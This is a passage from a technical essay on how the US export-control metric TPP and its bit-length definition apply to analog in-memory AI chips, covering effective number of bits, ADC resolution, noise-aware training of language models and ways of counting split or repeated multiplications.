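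Even the 2022 digital definition would have been ambiguous here, because the output could be either a column's exact sum or the ADC's reading of it. The exact sum can reach 255 × 15 × 256 = 979,200, which takes 20 bits, while the 8-bit ADC measures it in steps of 3840. If the exact sum counted as the output, the original chip would have scored about 13,100.

Under the February 2025 thresholds, a chip with a TPP of 5243 falls under 3A090.a whatever its size. At a TPP of 2621, the classification of a data center chip depends on its area. If all the logic area uses non-planar transistors, the chip falls under .a up to about 443 square millimeters, under .b from there to about 1638, and under neither beyond that. The exemption for chips not meant for data centers is available at 2621 but not at 5243, where the exporter has to look for a license exception.

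Bit length also matters well above these thresholds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to case-by-case review of license applications for certain commercially available chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (the speed of its links to ordinary working memory) under 6500 gigabytes per second, among other conditions. The TPP limit corresponds to 2625 TOPS at 8 bits and 5250 at 4. An analog chip that keeps its weights in its arrays needs little DRAM bandwidth, so the TPP limit is likely to matter more for it.

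### Values passed on as durations

All these cases have a digital code somewhere near the input, but a designer can also leave it out. The charge from a column collects on a capacitor, and a comparator holds its output high until a steadily rising voltage reaches the capacitor's voltage. This produces a pulse whose length is proportional to the charge. The pulse travels along a wire to a row of the next array and switches on the cells there for as long as it lasts. Two layers of the network can then do their multiplications without any circuit producing a digital code between them.

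In 2022, Caselli and colleagues knew of only a few such fully analog accelerators, all of them simulated. But these designs are the hardest case for the formula, because a pulse can last 40 nanoseconds, 40.3 nanoseconds or anything in between.

If the chip's pulses can begin and end only on clock ticks, it is reasonable to assign the input a bit length. Each pulse lasts a whole number of clock cycles, so if the longest lasts 255 cycles, an 8-bit word can represent every possible input. It shouldn't matter that no circuit on the chip stores this word.

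If the chip has no clock, the exporter could use the bit length of the chip's digital input. A chip that takes in 8-bit numbers at the first layer would then be rated at 8 bits for every layer. This is easy to check and matches what a customer sees, but it applies the first layer's bit length to multiplications in later layers, which have different inputs.

The exporter could instead say that a duration has no bit length, so only the weight has one. A weight with 16 levels has a bit length of 4. The 500-array chip's score would then fall from 5243 to roughly 2621, apart from a first layer that still takes 8-bit codes, just because its designer had removed the converters between layers. The chip would do the same arithmetic and might well be faster. If the weights are continuous too, the formula has no bit length to multiply by.

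One could also divide the longest pulse by the smallest difference in pulse length that the next array can reliably detect. This ratio is sensible for engineering, but it measures noise, which BIS doesn't ask about when it rates digital chips.

The code at the edge is probably the best of these for an unclocked design, though the text doesn't require it. A literal reading could give the arrays a TPP of zero, but a company would be unwise to rely on that for a chip that does the same work as a controlled one.

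### Word length in the older computer controls

BIS has had trouble with word length before. For more than a decade, until 2006, it rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating of each computing element was

TP = R × L, with L = 1/3 + WL/96,

where R is the element's effective calculating rate in millions of operations per second and WL is its word length in bits. BIS then added up the elements, often at a discount after the first. The factor L is 1 for 64-bit words, 2/3 for 32-bit words and 1/2 for 16-bit words.

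This formula gave processors higher ratings for using shorter word lengths. Splitting a 64-bit unit into four 16-bit units quadrupled the number of operations but only halved the weight of each, so the rating doubled. The processor's TPP would stay the same, because TPP weights each operation in direct proportion to its bit length.

By the 2000s, cheap processors had special short-word instructions for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2006) found that including these operations complicated the CTP calculation and overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed to distinguish ordinary machines from the vector supercomputers that mattered more for national security. BIS replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts only double-precision (64-bit) floating-point operations, with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors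 and 0.3 for others. Counting only 64-bit operations wouldn't work for AI chips, which do much of their work on short words.

BIS had considered other replacements for CTP, such as counting processors or including memory bandwidth. It objected that they raised problems of definition or required even more of the vendors' proprietary data. Using conductance levels as a bit length has both drawbacks, because BIS would have to define what counts as a level and the maker would have to disclose how it programs its cells.

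The 2006 rule also mentions entry 4A102, which controls hybrid computers used to model, simulate or integrate the designs of missiles and rockets. BIS identified these machines by their purpose, so an exporter could classify one without assigning a word length to its analog circuits.

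## Noise, converter resolution and effective number of bits

The export formula takes its bit length from the length of a digital code, which doesn't show how accurate an analog array is. An array with 8-bit inputs and an 8-bit ADC may give answers no better than those of a digital chip with 4-bit weights, because noise hides the finer differences. Engineers express this loss as the effective number of bits (ENOB), the resolution of an ideal converter that would show the same noise and distortion as the measured signal. ENOB is far less stable than code length, though it is the obvious candidate to replace bit length in TPP for analog chips because it would give a noisy chip a lower rating.

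### Where the errors come from

The circuit that programs a resistive cell stops when the conductance is close enough to the target. If the tolerance is 1 microsiemens, a cell with a target of 30 may end up at 29.2, and every later product from that cell is about 3% too small. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that this programming error is the dominant noise in IBM's 64-array phase-change chip. The error is larger in cells with higher conductance, but it is a smaller fraction of their value.

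Read noise, unlike programming error, changes from one calculation to the next. Slow electrical fluctuations in the memory material and the circuits make the same cell pass a slightly different current each time. Phase-change cells also drift toward lower conductance. Designers compensate by dividing the outputs by a single factor, such as 0.95 for a 5% loss, but this cannot correct for differences in drift between cells.

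Wire resistance causes an error that depends on the data. The voltage drop along a wire grows with the current, so a distant cell gives a smaller product when its neighbors also carry current.

An SRAM cell with a capacitor has no programming error or drift, because its bit is exactly 0 or 1. But manufactured capacitors differ slightly from one another. In a long column the differences largely cancel. With 256 capacitors, half of them charged, a random mismatch of 1% typically shifts the count by only about 0.08. Thermal noise, from the random motion of electrons, puts about 2 millivolts of uncertainty on a 1-femtofarad capacitor at room temperature. On 256 of them joined together, it is only about 0.13 millivolts, while one count is worth about 4 millivolts if the column's full range is 1 volt.

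The ADC adds two errors of its own. It rounds each value to the nearest step (quantization) and cuts off values outside its range (clipping). A wider range reduces clipping but makes the steps coarser. Caselli and colleagues calculate that their column of 1024 rows, with 8-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and a 1-volt range, needs steps no larger than about 0.7 millivolts. Covering the whole volt in such steps would take 11 bits. But nearly all the sums fall within a few tens of millivolts, and an ADC that covers only that narrower range needs about 5 effective bits.

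*Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) describes multiplications on a prototype chip with a million phase-change devices and notes that these errors accumulate differently from digital rounding errors.

### The ENOB formula

The standard formula is

ENOB = (SINAD − 1.76) / 6.02.

SINAD, the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio, is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the output. It is expressed in decibels, where 10 dB is a ratio of 10, 20 dB is a ratio of 100 and 50 dB is a ratio of 100,000.

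The two constants come from an ideal converter measuring a sine wave that just fills its range. Rounding to steps of size Δ leaves an error with an average power of Δ²/12. A sine wave that spans 2ⁿ steps has an average power of 2²ⁿΔ²/8. The ratio of signal power to error power is 1.5 × 2²ⁿ, or 6.02n + 1.76 in decibels. Each extra bit adds about 6 dB, and ENOB is the value of n for which this formula gives the measured SINAD.

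For example, an ideal 12-bit ADC has a SINAD of 74 dB. If a real one has a SINAD of 50 dB, its ENOB is (50 − 1.76) / 6.02, or 8.0. It still puts out 12 bits, but the lowest four are mostly noise.

The choice of a sine wave matters because a column in an array doesn't produce one. Its sums cluster around the average, and the ADC's range has to be wide enough for the rare large ones. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for any signal. With B bits, the signal-to-noise ratio after ideal rounding is about 6B + 4.8 decibels, minus the ratio of the signal's peak power to its average power. That ratio is 3 dB for a sine wave and 12 dB for a bell-shaped signal when the range extends four standard deviations either side of the average.

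A perfect 8-bit ADC has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 50 dB on a sine wave but only about 41 dB on typical dot products. The ENOB formula converts these ratios to about 8 bits and 6.5 bits. A rule based on ENOB would therefore have to specify the test signal, or makers could report values 1.5 bits apart for identical hardware.

### Output bits of a dot product

With 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, 256 products can add up to 255 × 255 × 256 = 16,646,400, which takes 24 bits to represent. In general, the number of bits needed is the input bits plus the weight bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, here 8 + 8 + 8. An 8-bit ADC that covers this whole range measures it in steps of 65,280. The largest possible single product is 65,025, so one cell's product could go from zero to its maximum without changing the output.

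The loss is smaller in practice, because sums near the maximum almost never occur. When the number of rows quadruples, the largest possible sum also quadruples, but the typical spread of the sums only doubles. An ADC can therefore cover the middle of the range and clip the rest. Gonugondla and colleagues find that, for a bell-shaped signal, clipping works best at four standard deviations from the average. In their simulations of columns with 7-bit inputs and weights, an ADC that clips this way meets a 40 dB target with 8 bits, however many rows the column has, while the exact sums take 16 to 20 bits.

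More ADC bits don't help much once the analog circuits limit the result. Noise powers add, so with all the ratios as plain numbers instead of decibels,

1/SNR(total) = 1/SNR(analog) + 1/SNR(inputs and weights) + 1/SNR(ADC).

In the simulated case, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 31 dB if the analog circuits were the only source of error, 41 dB with only the rounding of inputs and weights to 7 bits, and 40 dB with only the ADC. With all three, it is 30.1 dB. A perfect ADC would raise it to 30.6 dB, a gain of less than a tenth of an effective bit.

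Gonugondla and colleagues use this to derive a rule for how many ADC bits are useful. To lose no more than half a decibel of signal-to-noise ratio, the ADC needs at least (S + 16.3) / 6 bits, where S is the ratio at its input in decibels. That means 7 bits when S is 24 dB, 8 bits at 31 dB and 10 bits at 40 dB. Additional bits mostly record noise. For an SRAM array with 512 rows, the researchers also find an upper limit on S that depends on the available energy, area and voltage range.

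Neural networks don't need a very high signal-to-noise ratio. Gonugondla and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-known image-recognition networks stayed within one percentage point of their floating-point accuracy when the signal-to-noise ratio of their dot products was 10 to 40 dB, depending on the network and layer. They add that 4-bit precision, about 24 dB, is generally enough.

Later work lowered the requirement further for arrays that multiply single bits. With 256 rows of random bits, each product is 1 a quarter of the time, so the sum averages 64 and nearly always lies between about 43 and 85. It is also always a whole number. In *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025) use both facts to line up the ADC's steps with the likely sums. In their model of an SRAM array, this takes 3 fewer ADC bits than earlier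 methods and gives a signal-to-noise ratio 6 dB higher. The savings matter because ADCs can account for up to 60% of the energy such chips use.

Some designers instead limit the input bits per step, the weight bits per cell and the number of active rows so that the ADC can represent every possible sum exactly, in about 8 bits. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes this approach, which requires smaller arrays or fewer bits per weight.

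Most designers accept the loss of precision. Shanbhag and Roy (2022), in *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking*, examined more than 50 publications and found that the ADCs in SRAM designs had fewer bits than needed to represent the sum exactly, often far fewer.

A chip's converters can therefore have a quite different ENOB from its dot products. In the simulated case, the ADC has 8 bits, but the total signal-to-noise ratio of 30.1 dB corresponds to an ENOB of 4.7. If ENOB replaced bit length in the TPP formula, a 600 TOPS chip would have a TPP of 4800 based on the ADC and about 2800 based on the dot product.

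### Effective precision in different memories

Shanbhag and Roy found that chip designers rarely report the signal-to-noise ratio of the dot product itself. Instead, designers report how well some neural network performs on the chip, which depends on the network as much as on the chip.

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, programmed random weights into each of the 64 arrays on IBM's chip and sent 2048 random input vectors through each array. They compared the outputs with a double-precision calculation and then worked out which weights best fit the outputs. This separates the error due to wrong weights from other errors, such as read noise.

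Noise data from this chip suggest that its weights have an effective precision of about 4 bits. Büchel and colleagues simulated two language models with the chip's programming noise, and separately rounded the same models' weights to 4 bits. The larger model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks with the noise and 66.6% with the rounding. The smaller model averaged 40.9% with the noise and 41.9% with the rounding.

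Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, found a similar figure for other arrays. They simulated 512 × 512-cell arrays of phase-change and resistive memory and estimated the weights' effective precision at about 4 bits one day after programming.

Some published figures are much higher. *DARTH-PUM* (2026) gives the maximum precision of an analog memory device as roughly 6 to 12 bits, and TetraMem claims 11 bits for its resistive cells. These figures are for single devices, so they aren't directly comparable with the effective precision of a large array a day after programming. A chip maker could quote either kind of figure.

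None of these figures is for flash. The evidence for capacitor arrays comes from circuit models. Using these models, Gonugondla and colleagues found that sharing charge between capacitors suits designs that need a high signal-to-noise ratio, while discharging a wire through the cells suits designs that can tolerate a low one.

Network accuracy on a real chip is easier to find. IBM Research reports 92.81% for its 64-array chip on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. By a conservative formula from Shanbhag and Roy, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are enough to measure accuracy to within about two percentage points with 95% confidence. Measuring it to within one point would take 50,000 images.

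### Networks that tolerate the noise

Noise-aware training can help a network tolerate an imprecise chip. The software adds random errors to the weights during training, so the network learns weights that still work when slightly wrong. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, trained image-recognition networks this way and transferred them to phase-change devices with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Some networks work without this training. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes an IBM chip with 34 phase-change arrays, on which researchers implemented a speech network with 45 million weights without noise-aware retraining.

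Large language models are harder, partly because outsiders rarely have the original training data. Büchel and colleagues, at IBM and ETH Zürich, instead had each model generate 20 billion tokens (pieces of text). They then trained a copy to imitate the original on this text while the software added noise to the copy's weights. They also clipped the largest weights, which helped more than adding noise. They call the trained copies analog foundation models.

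The researchers started from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and tested the models in simulation, using noise data from the 64-array chip. The analog foundation models had 8-bit inputs and outputs. The digital baselines had 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations and were made with either LLM-QAT, which retrains the model with rounded weights, or SpinQuant, which converts an already trained model. The table gives average accuracy on the nine benchmarks.

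| Model and condition | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit, no noise | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Original, with analog noise | 62.0% | 35.7% |
| Analog foundation model, with analog noise | 66.2% | 40.9% |
| Digital, LLM-QAT | 65.7% | 40.2% |
| Digital, SpinQuant, fixed input range | 63.3% | 25.3% |
| Digital, SpinQuant, input range reset for each token | 67.6% | 42.4% |

The analog models do slightly better than LLM-QAT and slightly worse than the best version of SpinQuant, which needs extra circuitry to reset the range. Losses on hard tasks are larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, noise cut the original Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 79.9% to 58.5%, while the analog version reached 71.4%. Noise also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82% to about 73%. The analog version refused about 81% with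 noise.

Under the export formula's definition of bit length, in force since October 2023, a digital chip with 8-bit activations and 4-bit weights has a bit length of 8, and so does an analog chip with 8-bit inputs and about 16 usable weight levels. The two chips therefore get the same rating per operation, and they have about the same accuracy.

Training Phi-3-mini this way took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors. Karfakis and Gupta get most of the benefit without training. Their method subtracts the average input and restores its contribution digitally. It also rotates the weights, mixing them to spread out the large values. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7). Because the largest value is now smaller, the chip can use more of its conductance range for ordinary weights. Digital circuits undo the rotation afterward, so the network computes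 the same function as before.

The unmodified 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 scored 27.0% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, close to guessing, on simulated resistive arrays with 6-bit ADCs one day after programming. With the new method it scored 72.2%, compared with 74.4% in floating point. In a reproduction of IBM's setting, with a different average of benchmarks, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with the new method and 79.7% in IBM's trained version. The gap was wider for Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 42.8% and 45.5% respectively.

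Others keep the original weights in the arrays and train only a small add-on. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised the reasoning-test score of an analog version of Llama 3.1 8B from 37.98% to 70.74%, about 15 points below the digital version. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026), Li, Wu and Chen extend the idea to analog hardware that also does the training, and find that reshaping the inputs reduces the effect of noise on two Llama models.

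### ENOB in the control list

Entry 3A001.a.5.a of the Commerce Control List already distinguishes output bits from effective bits. It covers ADCs sold as separate chips and classifies them by resolution and sampling speed. A technical note defines resolution as the number of bits in the digital output and adds that ENOB "is not used to determine the resolution of the ADC". This wording appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation*, a December 2020 rule that corrected the US version of a list agreed among several dozen countries. An exporter should check the note against the current text.

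The difference between resolution and ENOB can determine whether an ADC needs a license. In the December 2020 text, the entry covers 12- and 13-bit ADCs that take more than 400 million samples per second, and 8- and 9-bit ADCs that take more than 1.3 billion. At 500 million samples per second, the 12-bit converter with an ENOB of 8.0 would be covered. If ENOB counted instead of resolution, it would be well below the limit.

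This note applies to ADCs and doesn't govern 3A090. But it shows that regulators who knew about ENOB chose the number of output bits instead, even for ADCs, the components ENOB describes best. That makes it harder to argue that "bit length" in 3A090, which BIS used without mentioning noise, means effective bits.

The December 2020 text also refers to a separate paragraph, 3A001.a.14, for integrated circuits that contain ADCs and store or process the digitized data. Analog in-memory chips with digital circuits do this, so a maker that uses very fast converters would also have to check that paragraph.

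### Putting ENOB into TPP

A clear advantage of ENOB over code length is that it exists for every chip. An unclocked design that passes pulses from layer to layer may have no code between its arrays, but an engineer can still measure the noise in its outputs. ENOB would also avoid giving two chips the same rating just because they have the same input code, even if one is far noisier.

The trouble is that the result depends on the network. Suppose that every cell has an independent random error of the same typical size, and that positive and negative weights balance. The signal and the error in a column then both grow with the square root of the number of rows, and the signal-to-noise ratio is just

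(typical weight / typical error)².

A chip scales the weights so that the largest one fills the conductance range. If the typical error is 3% of that range and the largest weight is 3 times the typical one, the ratio of typical weight to typical error is 11.1, which is 20.9 dB, or 3.2 effective bits. If the largest weight is 9 times the typical one, the ratio on the same chip falls to 11.4 dB, or 1.6 effective bits.

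A chip with 600 TOPS would have a TPP of about 1900 with one network and 960 with the other, and the lowest threshold in the February 2025 table is 1600. The owner could also raise the TPP with software. The rotations that Karfakis and Gupta use cut the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one by a factor of 2.5 in one network and 2.9 in another, which adds about 1.3 to 1.5 effective bits if the noise per cell stays the same.

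A chip's ENOB also depends on its settings. Le Gallo and colleagues can adjust the output precision of IBM's ADCs by changing the conversion time. Their chip can also handle positive and negative values together in one operation or separately in four, and they ran all their experiments in the slower, four-operation mode because it is more accurate. Multiplying the ENOB from a slow mode by the speed of a fast one would give a performance figure the chip can't reach. BIS would have to require the ENOB and speed from the same setting and then find the setting with the highest product.

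Conductance varies with temperature, and its drift makes the chip's answers less accurate over days. Karfakis and Gupta tested an older correction method from Joshi and colleagues on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They calibrated simulated phase-change arrays one second after programming, and five days later the accuracy was 7.2%. Under a rule based on ENOB, a chip's rating could therefore fall below a threshold in storage and rise above it again when the customer reprogrammed the cells.

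Under an export rule based on ENOB, a maker that wanted to avoid a license would have a strong incentive to test a warm, old and badly calibrated chip. Shanbhag and Roy warn that designers can inflate reported accuracy by choosing easy inputs, and a maker could lower it by choosing hard ones. It would be hard to prove that a maker had deliberately made its own chip look bad. BIS could limit this by prescribing a test with fixed weights, inputs, temperature and time after programming. IBM's test with random weights and 2048 inputs shows that such a procedure is practical.

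If BIS wants TPP to track what a chip can do for AI, even a perfect test of ENOB would not achieve that. The analog chips in the IBM simulations would count at about 4 bits by the ENOB of their weights, while the digital chip with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, which is about as accurate, would count at 8. The analog chip could then be about twice as fast before it reached the same TPP threshold.

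The ADC's ENOB is no better a guide to accuracy. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, where all ADC figures are effective bits, 4-bit converters lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points for vision models and 3.0 for language models, compared with 6- and 8-bit converters. If TPP were calculated from the ADC's ENOB, a cut from 8 bits to 4 would halve TPP.

Shortening the inputs reduced accuracy more. With 4-bit DACs as well as 4-bit ADCs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to about 61%, from 76.1% in floating point, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16's fell to about 74%, from 84.6%. A maker that shortens the input code to lower a chip's TPP therefore can't expect the same accuracy, even when the weights have only about 4 effective bits.

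## Counting operations that are split or repeated

The formula's other factor besides bit length, the number of MACs per second, is also ambiguous for many analog chips because they don't do a multiplication in a single step. Some split it into smaller multiplications on single bits, and some repeat it and average the results. An exporter can count either the individual steps or the finished multiplications, and with 8-bit numbers the choice can change a chip's TPP by a factor of 8.

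### The peak rate of an array

Every cell in an array performs one MAC per step, so the rate is rows times columns divided by the step time, as long as each column has its own ADC. If columns share converters, the converters set the pace:

MACs per second = rows × ADCs / time per conversion.

*Non-Volatile Memory Array Based Quantization- and Noise-Resilient LSTM Neural Networks* (2020) describes an array with 356 rows and 1024 columns. It has 64 ADCs, each of which serves 16 columns and takes 160 million samples per second. The array finishes 356 × 64 × 160 million MACs per second, or about 3.6 trillion, which is 7.3 TOPS at two operations per MAC. With an ADC on every column, it would reach 117 TOPS. At the design's 4-bit precision, the TPP is 29 with the shared ADCs and 467 with one per column. The lower figure is the sensible one, because the chip can't use a column's total until an ADC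 has read it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the theoretical peak and the manufacturer's highest claim as the same speed in its February 2025 text, but the two can differ widely for an analog chip. The 2020 design's reported throughput is about 3.4 TOPS, less than half of what its converters allow.

One reason for such gaps is that real networks rarely fill an array. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that the hardware is always busy. For example, some image-recognition layers apply a 3 × 3 filter to one channel at a time, which fills nine rows of a 1024-row column, or under 1%. A datasheet figure measured on such a layer would be accurate and useful to a customer, but it can't lower the TPP because the formula uses the theoretical peak.

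Datasheets also mix operating conditions. *A 65nm 8b-Activation 8b-Weight SRAM-Based Charge-Domain Computing-in-Memory Macro* (2022) reports the circuit's top speed, 51.2 billion operations per second, at a 1 GHz clock and its best energy efficiency at 240 MHz. The export formula requires the top speed, although the circuit runs at only about 12 billion operations per second in its most efficient setting if speed follows the clock.

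Even the theoretical peak of an analog array is partly a matter of judgment. A digital multiplier fails if the clock is too fast, but the voltage on an analog column approaches its final value gradually, so an early reading gives a rough answer. In the model by Sun and colleagues, the voltage settles to within one ADC step after 0.69 × τ × n, where n is the ADC's number of bits and τ is the time the voltage takes to get 63% of the way to its final value. That is 5.5τ for 8 bits and 2.8τ for 4 bits. The shortest step time the maker supports is a reasonable limit, since BIS refers exporters to the manufacturer's claims.

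Long columns also settle more slowly and need finer ADCs. With 2-bit inputs and the model's values for a 28-nanometer process, a conversion takes about 13.9 nanoseconds for 256 rows and 51.3 nanoseconds for 1024. A column with four times as many cells therefore performs only 8% more operations per second. An exporter who scaled up the speed of a 256-row array in proportion to the number of cells would overstate the TPP of a 1024-row array almost fourfold.

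Outsiders can check these figures. Shanbhag and Roy recalculated the throughput of published designs from each design's rows, ADCs and cycle time. Their results rarely differed from the reported values, and when one did, they used their own figure.

### Feeding in one bit at a time

The 2 × 2 array from the earlier example multiplied the inputs (3, 1) by its weights and gave 5 and 11. With bit-serial input, the same array takes two steps. In binary, 3 is 11 and 1 is 01, so the low bits of the inputs are (1, 1) and the high bits are (1, 0).

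| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, low bits (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Step 2, high bits (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Low + 2 × high | 5 | 11 |

A digital circuit doubles the second result and adds it to the first. Each row needs only an on-off switch instead of a DAC. A column's total can't exceed 6 in either step, so a 3-bit ADC is enough, whereas the one-step version needed 5 bits. But each multiplication takes twice as long.

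Designers can split the weights too. An 8-bit weight takes eight SRAM cells, so with bit-serial input an 8 × 8-bit MAC consists of 64 one-bit MACs. Suppose a chip performs R trillion one-bit MACs per second. It then finishes R/64 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, and there are two ways to calculate its TPP:

- counting finished 8-bit MACs: 2 × (R/64) × 8 = R/4
- counting one-bit MACs: 2 × R × 1 = 2R

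The second result is 8 times the first. If R is 3200, the chip runs at 100 TOPS on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 800 by the first count, which is below every threshold in the February 2025 text. By the second count its TPP is 6400, which puts the chip in 3A090.a. In the lower-tier entry 3A991.p, whose formula has not included bit length since October 2023, the two counts differ by the full factor of 64.

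The problem remains even when one cell stores the whole weight. If a chip performs M trillion MACs per second with one-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, the longest input to each multiplication is the 8-bit weight, so counting every step gives 2 × M × 8 = 16M. An 8-bit input takes eight steps, so counting only finished MACs gives 2 × (M/8) × 8 = 2M. The two results again differ by a factor of 8, but here the difference comes entirely from the rate, because the bit length is 8 in both counts.

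For any way of splitting a MAC, the overcount is

pieces per MAC × longest input to a piece / longest input to the whole MAC.

Sun and colleagues tested their model against three analog SRAM designs that split their MACs in different ways. The table treats each one-bit cell as holding a separate piece of the weight.

| Input bits / weight bits | Input bits per step | Pieces per MAC | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
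| 7 / 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 / 8 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 / 8 | 1 | 64 | 8 |

### Speeds in "1b-TOPS"

Researchers often quote speeds that already count the pieces. In the convention Shanbhag and Roy use, a chip's 1b-TOPS figure is its ordinary TOPS multiplied by the number of input bits and the number of weight bits. The 100 TOPS chip has 100 × 8 × 8 = 6400 1b-TOPS. This lets engineers compare designs that work on numbers of different lengths.

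To convert 1b-TOPS to TPP, the exporter divides by the shorter of the two bit lengths, which here gives 6400 / 8 = 800. For a chip with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the exporter would divide by 4. Multiplying 6400 by a bit length of 8 would give 51,200, which is 64 times too high. Using 6400 itself as the TPP, on the grounds that each operation has one bit, would give a figure 8 times too high.

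Papers also differ in what they count as an operation. To count every MAC as two operations, Shanbhag and Roy had to multiply some published efficiencies by the product of the two bit lengths and others by twice that product.

Other researchers normalize differently. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) multiplies energy efficiency by the number of input bits, weight bits and output bits. Its design has 4-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 4-bit outputs, so its normalized 3558.4 TOPS per watt is 111.2 before normalization. The paper compares the normalized figure with 103.2 for an older system that has 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 4-bit outputs. The new design is 34 times as efficient by the normalized figures and about 9 times as efficient without the bit factors. Both have a TPP of about 27, because the older system runs about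 twice as fast on numbers half as long.

*Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst, 2023) avoids one-bit figures because they would give a "distorted representation" of the designs. For export purposes, BIS assumes the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so a startup that copies a 1b-TOPS figure from its research paper into a brochure may have claimed 64 times its chip's real speed. The startup should print the ordinary figure next to the 1b-TOPS figure.

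### Partial products and short-word modes

The maker of a bit-serial chip has a good objection to the one-bit count. An ordinary digital multiplier also multiplies two 8-bit numbers by forming 64 one-bit products in logic gates and adding them up. Nobody counts those products as separate operations. If BIS did, the chip in its own example, with 600 TOPS at 8 bits, would have a TPP of 38,400 instead of 4800.

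The one-bit count would also give similar chips very different TPPs. The 65-nanometer circuit from 2022 combines all the bits in analog form and finishes an 8 × 8-bit MAC in one clock cycle with a single conversion. A bit-serial chip with the same 8-bit speed would get 8 times the TPP of the 2022 circuit, though a customer running an 8-bit network would see no difference.

However, the comparison with a digital multiplier isn't perfect, because the additions happen in a different order. A multiplier first combines all the one-bit products of a single pair of numbers, so it never holds a useful result for one bit alone. A bit-serial array adds down the column first, so each step produces a complete dot product of one-bit numbers, which the ADC outputs in digital form. A neural network with one-bit inputs and weights needs these dot products. If the chip lets software read them before the shifting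 and adding, it can run such a network at the full rate R.

BIS's instruction to use the highest TPP applies when a chip "is designed for MAC computation with multiple bit lengths". On ordinary digital chips the choice often makes no difference, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. On a fully bit-serial chip, halving both bit lengths makes it four times as fast, so the TPP doubles. This is how the chip with R = 3200 comes out:

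| Input × weight | Trillions of MACs per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 bits | 50 | 8 | 800 |
| 4 × 4 bits | 200 | 4 | 1600 |
| 2 × 2 bits | 800 | 2 | 3200 |
| 1 × 1 bit | 3200 | 1 | 6400 |

A chip that always combines the pieces into 8-bit results is designed for one bit length, so 800 is the fair figure. If the maker offers all four modes, the figure under the instruction is 6400, even if no customer ever uses the one-bit mode. This seems to me the best reading of the text, but it depends on the word "designed", which BIS doesn't explain.

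For example, a maker might ship the chip with the short modes disabled in software, and BIS could reasonably answer that the hardware still has them.

The same question arises for digital in-memory chips. All four digital designs that Sun and colleagues modeled take their inputs one or two bits at a time. For chips that split their multiplications, whether analog or digital, the criteria are less clear than BIS said they were when it replaced the old calculation in October 2023. It wrote in the Federal Register that the new notes define "clear, objective criteria".

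The count also matters for the November 2026 data center limit of 12,000,000 TPP, which can apply across several linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster. If each chip has a TPP of 6400, 1875 of them reach the limit. If each has a TPP of 800, the chip isn't in 3A090, so the control wouldn't apply no matter how many were installed.

### Averaging repeated reads

A chip can also repeat a multiplication and average the results to make it more accurate. Averaging K independent reads reduces the power of the read noise by a factor of K. That improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log10 K decibels, which is ½ log2 K effective bits at about 6 decibels per bit. Four reads add one bit and sixteen add two.

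The number of finished MACs per second falls by the same factor K. For a 600 TOPS chip with 8-bit inputs and 4 effective bits, averaging four reads has this effect:

| | One read | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of finished MACs per second | 300 | 75 |
| TPP at the nominal 8 bits | 4800 | 1200 |
| Effective bits | 4 | 5 |
| TPP at the effective bits | 2400 | 750 |

The single read gives the higher TPP under both definitions. This holds for any K if one read has more than half an effective bit, as it does on every useful chip. The sum of four 8-bit ADC readings is a 10-bit number, but it is an output, and outputs have not counted in the formula since October 2023.

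The fastest and least precise mode therefore determines the rating. A maker can't lower a chip's TPP by recommending a slower mode, such as the four-operation mode on IBM's chip, if the customer can still choose the fast one. If the circuit can only operate by averaging four reads, a TPP of 1200 is defensible. An exporter could also count each of the four reads as a separate MAC, but that would bring the TPP back to 4800.

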